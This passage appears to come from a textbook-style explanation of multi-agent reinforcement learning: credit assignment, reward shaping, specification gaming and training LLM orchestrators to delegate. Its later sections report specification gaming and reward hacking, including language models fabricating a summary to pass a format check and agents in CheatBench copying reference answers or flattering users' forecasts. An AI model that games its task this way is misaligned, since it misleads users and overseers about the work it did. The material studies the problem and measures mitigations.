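| Individual reward for treating land in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward, from replaying each step without the agent's treatment | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Difference rewards outperformed each of the other rewards in all eight paired runs. The individual reward credits both crews for treating the same patch, as in the shelf example, while the difference reward gives no credit for the duplicate work.

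Moghaddasi then compared the credit from four trained critics with the effects measured by replaying each action to the end of the fire. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times too large. Chance events can change the outcome of a fire far more than one agent's choice can, so a critic can predict the total return accurately while badly misjudging the small differences between actions. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as untrained critics did.

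The exaggeration may not matter much for training, because MAPPO rescales credit within each batch. A wrong ranking would matter more, but the replays were too noisy to show the right ranking. Half of the teams trained on learned credit also got stuck on policies that could no longer change, although removing the limit that caused this didn't improve the results. These findings apply to one simulator and one kind of critic. In Foerster and colleagues' original StarCraft tests, COMA did significantly better than other actor-critic methods.

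Dividing the reward isn't always necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trains teams of language models on one shared reward, cites earlier studies in which PPO agents trained on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment. This is compatible with the results from the wildfire simulator, where accurate credit helped but a learned estimate of it did no better than having none.

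### Rewarding progress

Even accurate credit may come late. A robot that earns 10 for a delivery gets nothing when it picks up the package, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Adding these rewards is called *reward shaping*, and it can teach the wrong behavior. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination earned extra reward for every step it stayed balanced, and it learned to ride in circles.

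Suppose a robot has one package to deliver, which takes 4 steps after the pickup and earns 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.95. The delivery is worth 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.15 at the time of the pickup. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each pickup, which brings the total to 9.15. But the robot can also pick the package up, drop it, and pick it up again every two steps:

$$1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9025} \approx 10.26$$

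Repeatedly picking up and dropping the package now earns more reward than delivering it, so the best policy is to do so forever. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) imagine furniture-assembling robots that do the same with a screw.

*Potential-based shaping* solves this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

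$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 1 while the robot carries the package and 0 otherwise. Picking it up earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and dropping it earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The drop comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.95, and each loop of picking up and dropping the package adds up to 0. On the way to a delivery, the robot gains 0.95 at the pickup, loses 0.05 on each of three carrying steps, and loses 1 when it hands the package over. With discounting, these also add up to 0.

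| Total value at the first pickup | Pick up and drop forever | Deliver after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 8.15 |
| Task reward and 1 per pickup | 10.26 | 9.15 |
| Task reward and potential-based shaping | 0 | 8.15 |

The extra rewards cancel in every case, because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\left(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right) + \gamma\left(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

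Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the robot's policy can't change that. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for single agents in 1999.

Shaping still helps because it rewards the robot sooner. The robot receives 0.95 at the first pickup and loses it later, so it learns that picking up packages is promising before it has ever delivered one. For Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as raising the initial value estimates by Φ(s) in each state.

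The cancellation requires the potential to be 0 when an episode ends. Otherwise, a robot that finished its shift still holding a package would keep part of the pickup reward. The shaping formula also has to use the same γ as the learning algorithm. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning, which breaks the guarantee, but found the effect negligible in practice. In the package example, the same mismatch would make the loop worth about 0.51 instead of 0, which is still far less than a delivery.

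### What the guarantee means for a team

With several learners, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the guarantee is instead stated in terms of Nash equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing its policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of every policy available to agent i by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so agent i's best responses stay the same.

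*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a converse. A shaping reward that depends on the current and next states but isn't potential-based may change the equilibria in some game.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small two-agent game. The first agent can choose a safe route, which earns 9, or a risky one. On the risky route, both agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching actions. Without shaping, the agents learned to earn the full 10 in 72% of 100 runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%.

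With the bad potential, the agents settled on the safe reward of 9. They didn't learn to mismatch, because mismatching wasn't an equilibrium and potential-based shaping couldn't make it one. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave a plain bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatched state, the agents learned to mismatch, although they lost 10 points of task reward each time. The bad potential therefore lowered the agents' reward by 1 point in this game, but a bad potential could lower it much more in a game whose equilibria differ more in reward.

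The theorem also doesn't show that the task reward matches the designer's aim. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the intended aim. This proxy counted the squares that a sensor didn't register as dirty. Potential-based shaping guided the robot first to the dirt and then to the bin. The trained robot scored 23 on the proxy by covering dirt with rugs, and it put none in the bin. The shaping worked correctly, since covering the dirt was a good policy under the reward the designer had written.

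Accurate credit has the same limitation. In the beach problem, the best total comes from putting seven people on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. This scores about 10.3, compared with 5.7 for spreading everyone evenly. Difference rewards help agents find this arrangement, whether or not the designer wanted to leave 72 people on an overcrowded section.

### Combining difference rewards and shaping

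A difference reward measures how much an agent contributed to the team's score, and shaping adds hints about which states to reach. Devlin and colleagues combined them in two ways. *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP) keeps the shared reward and uses the score the team would have had without agent i as that agent's potential. *Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (DRiP) adds shaping from a hand-written potential to the difference reward.

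DRiP did best in every comparison. On the beach, it converged up to 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. On the large grid, where agents had to find the points of interest, it did 196% better with a potential that only encouraged them to leave the centre. CaP needs no such hints and always beat the plain shared reward. On the beach, CaP did worse than the shared reward shaped with a well-chosen potential when agents made one move, but better when they made five. A bad potential lowered the final score under both DRiP and the shaped shared reward.

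CaP preserves the equilibria of the original game because it adds only potential-based shaping to the shared reward. DRiP preserves the equilibria of the game played with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original game. Over several steps, an agent can influence the term that its difference reward subtracts. Suppose a teammate would deliver a crate if robot 4 didn't, so robot 4's difference reward for delivering it is 0. If robot 4 first pushes the crate into a corner that only robot 4 can reach, the team would score nothing without robot 4, and its difference reward for the delivery rises to 10, even though the team earns no more than before.

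### Whether a subgoal reward is shaping

Robot 4's reward for getting to shelf 12 replaces the task reward, which a feudal worker doesn't receive. Shaping adds to the task reward, so robot 4's reward isn't shaping, even though it measures progress and arrives before the delivery. The guarantee that the best policies for the original reward are still best after shaping therefore doesn't apply.

Writing the subgoal reward in potential form doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose robot 4 is 20 metres from shelf 12, its potential is minus its distance from the shelf, and it receives only the shaping term. If it never moves, it receives 0.05 × 20 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 20. If it drives straight to the shelf, it also receives 20, because the discounted sum is always −Φ(s₀). The reward therefore doesn't favour either policy. A worker can learn from a subgoal reward only if the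 reward makes some policies better than others, and potential-based shaping is designed not to do that.

Some workers do keep the task reward and receive extra rewards on top of it, including those in the feudal network for video games and the air-ground delivery system. These extra rewards aren't differences in potential, so they can change which policy is best, as the pickup bonus did. The shaping code that a language model writes in Urgun and Gungor's *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) can do so for the same reason. A designer can reduce this risk by converting a bonus to potential form or by shrinking its weight to zero during training, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes.

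A subtask reward can count as shaping if it meets both conditions. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent has its own subtask, described by a diagram of states much like a reward machine, and the team earns its task reward only when every agent has finished. Each agent's potential depends on whether it has completed its own subtask, and the method adds the shaping term to the task reward. This gives the agent early feedback on its own part without changing the best policies for the whole task. In the experiments, shaping was crucial to learning those policies.

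If a manager redirected robot 4 to shelf 7 while it was on its way to shelf 12, the potential would change too. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to such cases in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The program has to calculate a state's potential when the agent enters it and use the same number when the agent leaves. If it recalculated the potential after the order changed, the terms would no longer cancel, and robot 4 could gain or lose reward just because of the change.

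## Misspecified rewards and specification gaming

A team can learn quickly from a well-divided, well-shaped reward and still do the wrong job if that reward misses the intended aim.

### Wrong rewards and gaming behaviour

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward as written and the intended aim, and it exists before any agent starts training. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the reward or instruction as written but not the intended aim. It is called *reward hacking* if the agent learned the behaviour because training rewarded it, though many researchers use the last two terms interchangeably.

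A misspecified reward doesn't always lead to gaming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained simulated cars to shorten journeys without accelerating too hard. One version of the reward put too little weight on avoiding hard acceleration. Larger neural networks had made gaming worse in other tests, but in this one they did not lower the correctly weighted reward.

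Gaming can also occur when the reward is correctly specified. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders received a reward of 1 when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

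After 380 million episodes, the seekers found a way around this. They climbed a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything. Packt Hub lists two other exploits from the project. Hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upward.

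The seekers' reward was right for hide-and-seek, but the simulated physics allowed moves the designers hadn't intended, such as box surfing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments as separate causes because they usually need different repairs. Baker and colleagues used a reward penalty of 10 to keep agents from going too far outside the play area, whereas the natural way to stop box surfing is to change the movement rules. The distinction between the two causes isn't sharp, since a designer could also have penalised surfing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests identifying a simulator bug by checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour.

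### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when training on a proxy could make an agent worse at the intended aim. They compare the proxy with a *true reward*, which captures that aim. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

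where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

Suppose a package is worth 10 if it arrives on time, 5 if it arrives late and 0 if it arrives broken. The proxy reward is 10 if the package arrives on time and 0 otherwise.

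| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 10 | 10 |
| Always late | 5 | 0 |
| Always broken | 0 | 0 |
| On time with probability 0.2, otherwise broken | 2 | 2 |

The proxy is unhackable if only the first three policies are possible. It gives late and broken packages the same reward, but it never reverses the true order of two policies. Adding the fourth policy makes the proxy hackable, because switching from "always late" to the fourth policy raises the proxy return from 0 to 2 and lowers the true return from 5 to 2.

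Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same return, so the agent learns nothing from it. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with weights set by the reward. Action probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so if two rewards rank policies differently, some change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

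Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. But any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies above others without reproducing the true ranking. The set of all deterministic policies is finite if there are finitely many states and actions.

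The theorem doesn't give the designer an unhackable proxy, and reasonable simplifications of the reward can fail. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot should clean three rooms worth 1 point each. Rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because the robot would prefer cleaning just the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms.

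A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to gaming, because training may never reach the harmful policies. The definition of hackability also takes into account policies that score badly on the proxy but do a great deal of good. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue doing so.

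*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one that depends on a *reference policy*, such as the one the robots use now. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and reward hacking occurs if

$$J_{true}(\pi^{*}_{proxy}) < J_{true}(\pi_{ref})$$

where π*_proxy is the best policy for the proxy. In the package example, that policy always delivers on time and has a true return of 10. If the robots now average 5, training them fully on the proxy would help, even though the proxy is hackable in the stricter sense. This definition seems more useful for deciding whether to train on a particular proxy, but it says little about what happens if training stops at a policy that isn't the best one.

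### The cleaning robot and its penalty

Osei's cleaning robot learned to hide dirt under rugs, which shows how hard it can be to design a proxy reward that distinguishes good work from bad. The robot's world has 25 squares, including four dirty squares and a bin. In each 40-step episode, the robot can move, vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The true reward counts only the pieces that reach the bin.

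Before training the robot, Osei ran two scripted policies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and averaged 24.0 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward. The other took the dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. The proxy therefore did not favor using the bin, and covering dirt is much easier to discover because it takes a single action.

Osei then added a penalty of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The training reward subtracted twice the total penalty.

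| Final policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces in the bin, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

The second robot stopped covering dirt, but it ended the episode with an undelivered piece, which also counts towards the cost. Over an episode, the cost exactly measures the gap between the two rewards:

$$\text{gain in proxy score} = \text{pieces in the bin} + \text{cost}$$

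This holds because a piece that no longer registers as dirt must be in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. If a hard limit kept the cost at K or below, the number of pieces in the bin would be at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei proves this bound but didn't train a robot with a hard limit.

In the equation, subtracting the cost once from the proxy gain leaves exactly the true reward, so the penalty is an indirect way of specifying that reward. Designing it required knowing every way to game the proxy, and Osei could list both because the environment was very small.

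The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the first robot's. Both robots trained on a single layout. The first robot's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a start of 20 clean squares and the reported gain of 2 give a score of 22, not 23.

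### Failures that look like gaming

Osei's scripted policies suggest a general check, which is to make the agents behave as intended and see whether their reward rises. If it doesn't, the reward doesn't favour the intended behaviour, and either the reward or the environment probably needs changing. If it does, training has failed to find a policy that scores higher under the current reward. Four problems can cause this failure, and each needs a different fix.

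#### Wrong credit

A critic may credit robot C with deliveries that robots A and B made, so C keeps idling. To test this, an engineer can replay the same moments with a different action for C, as Moghaddasi did in the wildfire simulator. If C's idling contributes nothing to the task reward in the replays, the credit is wrong. If an agent is gaming the reward, the replays would instead confirm that its suspicious action raises the reward.

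#### Failure to coordinate

Agents can also get stuck on a mediocre joint policy. In an example from *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), two agents receive a reward of 10 if both choose the best action, 5 if both choose a second-best action, and 1 if they choose differently. Once both have learned to choose the second-best action, an agent that tries the best one alone sees its reward drop from 5 to 1. Switching increases an agent's expected reward only if its partner chooses the best action more than 4/13 of the time, or about 31%.

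*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, uses *relative overgeneralisation* for cases where agents keep a worse joint action because changing one agent's action at a time makes the old choice look right. It uses *miscoordination* for cases where several joint policies are equally good and the agents fail to settle on the same one. Changing both agents' actions at once distinguishes the two problems, because under relative overgeneralisation the reward can then rise, for example from 5 to 10.

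Incorrect credit assignment can also cause this failure. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods such as VDN and QMIX restrict how the agents' values combine, which may lead to poor credit assignment and so to a worse joint policy.

#### A social dilemma

Suppose two companies' robots share an aisle, and each company correctly rewards its own robot for its own deliveries. If the robots take turns, each gets a reward of 4. If one pushes in while the other waits, the one that pushes in gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push in, each gets 2. Each robot gets more by pushing in, whatever the other does, but both would get more by taking turns than by both pushing in.

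This is a *social dilemma*. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes two possible reasons not to cooperate: *greed*, because exploiting a cooperative partner earns more reward, and *fear*, because a cooperative agent may be exploited. Both reasons apply in the aisle. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extended the idea of social dilemmas from single choices to policies that unfold over time.

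The test is to give each robot a share of the other's reward and train them again. In the aisle, once the robots exchange more than a quarter of their rewards, taking turns becomes the better choice for each robot, whatever the other does. *SocialJax* (2025) ran this test in a set of simulated dilemmas and found that some exchange was necessary for good outcomes in all of them. If one company owned both robots and wanted the most deliveries overall, the same individual rewards would be misspecified because they would not match its aim.

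#### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is specified correctly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

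Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, although the reward stayed the same. Some agents collect the coin by accident, so a raw success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An improved training method raised the rate to 71.70%.

Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent can learn to pursue a subgoal as if it were the goal. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

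*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a similar problem. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent kept following and lost reward, even though it could observe its losses. A worker trained only with a good manager might likewise learn to follow its manager's subgoals even when they reduce reward.

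An engineer can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming by calculating the training reward in the new situation. The reward is low in goal misgeneralisation and high in gaming. To count as goal misgeneralisation, the agent must also remain competent. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they classify as a capability failure.

### Finding the fault in a hierarchy

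When the problem is gaming or a bad reward, a hierarchy has three places where the fault may lie.

| Fault | Warehouse case | What the engineer would find | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task reward misses the aim | It counts packages, so the manager sends robots to small, nearby orders and large ones never leave | Robots reach their shelves and the task reward is high, but large orders pile up | Add a penalty that grows with an order's age |
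| The manager's subgoals pay without helping | A bonus for easy subgoals leads the manager to send robots to shelves beside them | Robots reach their shelves and the manager's total reward is high, but the task reward is low | Reduce or remove the bonus |
| The subgoal reward doesn't require reaching the subgoal | Robot 4 counts as being at shelf 12 if it is within a metre, so it stops behind the shelf in the next aisle | The subgoal reward is high, but the robot is in the wrong aisle and the task reward is low | Measure distance along the aisles, or require a scan of the shelf's label |

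Some methods give the manager a bonus for choosing easy subgoals. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) does this so that subgoals aren't too hard to reach, and Srivastava and Jerath reward their manager for choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes. Suppose a delivery earns the manager 5 and takes four subgoals, each with a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 7. If four trivial subgoals take the same time and have a bonus of 2 each, the manager earns 8 without delivering anything, which is more than it earns for the delivery.

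The sign of a bad bonus is that the manager's total reward rises while the task reward falls. Reaching every subgoal but doing poorly overall is not enough to identify one, because robots that leave by the wrong door do the same.

The robot behind shelf 12 exploits a known weakness of straight-line distance. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* instead measures distance in a learned space, which is meant to place two positions far apart if it's hard to get from one to the other. A worker could still exploit any errors in the learned space.

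#### How faults spread

A fault in the task reward affects every worker, because the manager learns from that reward which subgoals to assign. If the reward undervalues large customer orders, all 24 robots in a warehouse may spend their time on small ones, even if each robot's own reward is correct. Inspecting or retraining the robots won't fix the problem, because they are already pursuing the subgoals the manager assigns.

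A fault in a worker's reward can also make the manager misjudge a subgoal's value. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the manager estimates that value from the task reward collected while the worker pursues the subgoal, and the worker earns its own reward for getting closer. Suppose reaching shelf 12 leads to a delivery worth 10, but robot 4, rewarded for getting closer, stops in the next aisle nine times out of ten. The manager learns that "go to shelf 12" is worth about 1 and chooses another subgoal worth 4. It undervalues reaching shelf 12 even though its own task reward is correct.

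Dayan and Hinton's rule of updating a manager only when its workers follow orders doesn't prevent this if the system wrongly records that robot 4 obeyed. Repairing the worker's reward may not be enough either, because the manager has to try shelf 12 again to learn that the order now works, and it may rarely do so after its estimate of the order's value has fallen. It makes sense to check the subgoal rewards first, because the manager's choices are hard to judge until its workers actually reach their subgoals. This follows from how the rewards work, but measuring the size of the effects would require experiments that introduce the same error at each level.

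### Gaming in more capable agents

A more capable agent can be better at gaming a task as well as at doing it. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some tests, the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. In five of the nine, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a clear change in behaviour.

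In one traffic test, the aim was to shorten the average journey time, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks let a car merge onto a highway, while those with larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the car on the ramp was stuck.

Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even when agents learned to game them. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting usually earned higher game scores as their networks grew, although some exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

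One of the five failures depends on a debatable choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money, but other patients might prefer the safer treatment.

#### Language models in 2026

Language models can game a task even after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured this in eight settings. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. The model counted as gaming the task if it made up a summary that passed a simple format check.

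One study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase probably came from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't make enough progress on a task to game it. Most of the models in the study date from 2025.

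More recent agents still game tasks often. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine agents, all current in September 2026, on tasks from ten categories, such as mathematics, writing and software engineering. In all but one category, the tasks made clear that the agent should do its own work but left an opportunity to cheat, such as a reference answer it could find. The remaining category measured how far an agent shifted its forecasts towards the user's views. Overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

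On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models from the same companies. They found fewer opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they found. But capability isn't the only factor, since Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the current agents.

Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the instructions. The table shows the overall cheating scores, in per cent, for the four agents they tested with it.

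| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 74.9 | 36.7 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Told to do its own work | 79.6 | 22.0 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Told not to cheat | 58.9 | 17.0 | 13.1 | 2.8 |

The reminders worked very well for GPT-6 Astra but not for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software that connects a model to its tools can matter just as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases with its developer's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. A score therefore describes a model in a particular setup. A low score also doesn't show that an agent is honest, because the agent may cheat when it finds an opportunity the test didn't include.

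## Training a language model to delegate

A language model, called the *orchestrator*, can delegate parts of a long task to other language models, called its *sub-agents*. The orchestrator and sub-agents correspond to the manager and workers in a warehouse, except that the orchestrator writes its subgoals in ordinary language.

### Subgoals as written briefs

In early 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model trained with reinforcement learning to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes two tools for delegating. One creates a sub-agent with a name and a role, and the other sends a sub-agent a written task, or *brief*. Several sub-agents can work at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes. The main agent, or orchestrator, can also search the web and run code itself, so it has to decide whether to delegate.

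A warehouse manager has a fixed number of robots, but an orchestrator chooses how many sub-agents to create. According to the launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's AI service, the maximum is 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, such as searches and page visits.

Delegating also saves space in the orchestrator's *context*, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. A long search can fill the context. When a sub-agent runs the search, it fills its own context and passes only its conclusions to the orchestrator.

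A brief can express almost any subgoal, but it doesn't provide a subgoal reward. In Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies, a worker's reward was based on the worker's distance from a landmark. No such formula measures how close a sub-agent is to finding out how many batsmen were run out in a 1987 cricket match. Designers therefore have to train the orchestrator without training the sub-agents, or find another way to assess what the sub-agents return.

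### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot took the first option. Its sub-agents are *frozen* copies of an earlier version of the model, so they don't change while the orchestrator learns. Moonshot says that training both levels together can be unstable and raises the usual credit-assignment problem, because the final result doesn't reliably show how well each sub-agent did. With frozen sub-agents, the orchestrator can treat their messages as observations, much as it treats search results. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

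The orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{parallel} + \lambda_2\, r_{finish} + r_{perf}$$

Here r_perf is the task reward, which measures the quality of the final answer. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish is the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale these two bonuses, and Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training.

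The creation bonus is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could delegate. This can easily happen early in training, because an orchestrator that hasn't learned to write good briefs may do better alone. If it does, training reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator stops getting the practice it needs to delegate well.

But the creation bonus can cause another failure, *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot classifies this as reward hacking and added the finishing bonus to prevent it.

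To see how the terms interact, suppose a correct answer earns 1, each bonus ranges from 0 to 1, and both weights start at 0.3 (these figures are invented).

| What the orchestrator does | Chance of a correct answer | Share of subtasks finished | Reward with creation bonus only | Reward with both bonuses | Reward once both weights are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.5 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
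| Creates many sub-agents with hopeless briefs | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Creates many sub-agents with trivial briefs | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Divides the task well | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.60 |

With only the creation bonus, hopeless briefs earn more than working alone. Adding the finishing bonus widens the gap between hopeless briefs and a good division from 0.30 to 0.54, which makes the good division easier to learn. But it also rewards trivial briefs, such as asking a sub-agent for today's date, just as a bonus in a warehouse can reward easy subgoals. How much this weakness matters depends on what counts as a finished subtask, which Moonshot doesn't specify. Only the rewards in the last column fully remove the incentive to create useless sub-agents.

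These bonuses aren't potential-based shaping, so they can change which policy is best until their weights reach zero. If they disappear too early, however, the orchestrator may go back to working alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, lists this as a way for serial collapse to return and recommends reducing the weights in stages.

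The survey describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over doing the work in sequence, but Moonshot defines it as a reward for creating sub-agents. A speedup reward would give the orchestrator much less reason to create useless sub-agents, because they don't speed anything up.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that favour delegation, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large set of documents. A single agent would struggle to finish these within its step limit. Moonshot did not instruct the model to work in parallel, so the model had to discover that this helps.

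### What the scores leave open

Moonshot tested the trained model on three benchmarks, both alone and as the orchestrator of a swarm. In BrowseComp, the model looks for facts that are hard to find on the web. In WideSearch, it collects information into large tables, and the score reflects both missing and incorrect entries. The third benchmark is Moonshot's own and covers jobs such as downloading many files or reading more than 100 documents.

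| Test | Alone | Alone, with context management | With the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp can be matched without delegation. Without context management, a question counts as a failure if the agent runs out of context. The middle column shows the same agent when it simply discards its history whenever the history gets too long. This alone gains 14.3 points, and the swarm scores another 3.5 points higher. The comparison also doesn't hold total work constant, since on BrowseComp the orchestrator can take up to 15 steps and each of its sub-agents up to 100.

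The swarm has a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, it reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the speedup grew as the target score rose.

Moonshot didn't publish results for training without the creation bonus, without the finishing bonus, or with sub-agents that also learn. It also didn't publish the bonuses' weights or how quickly it reduced them. During training, accuracy and the number of sub-agents working in parallel rose together. This could mean that delegating helped, or that the model got better at searching while the creation bonus separately encouraged it to create more sub-agents. The results show that the whole system works, but not which parts of the reward are necessary.

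### Counting the longest branch

If three sub-agents work at the same time, the orchestrator waits only for the slowest. Moonshot therefore measures the length of an attempt in *critical steps*:

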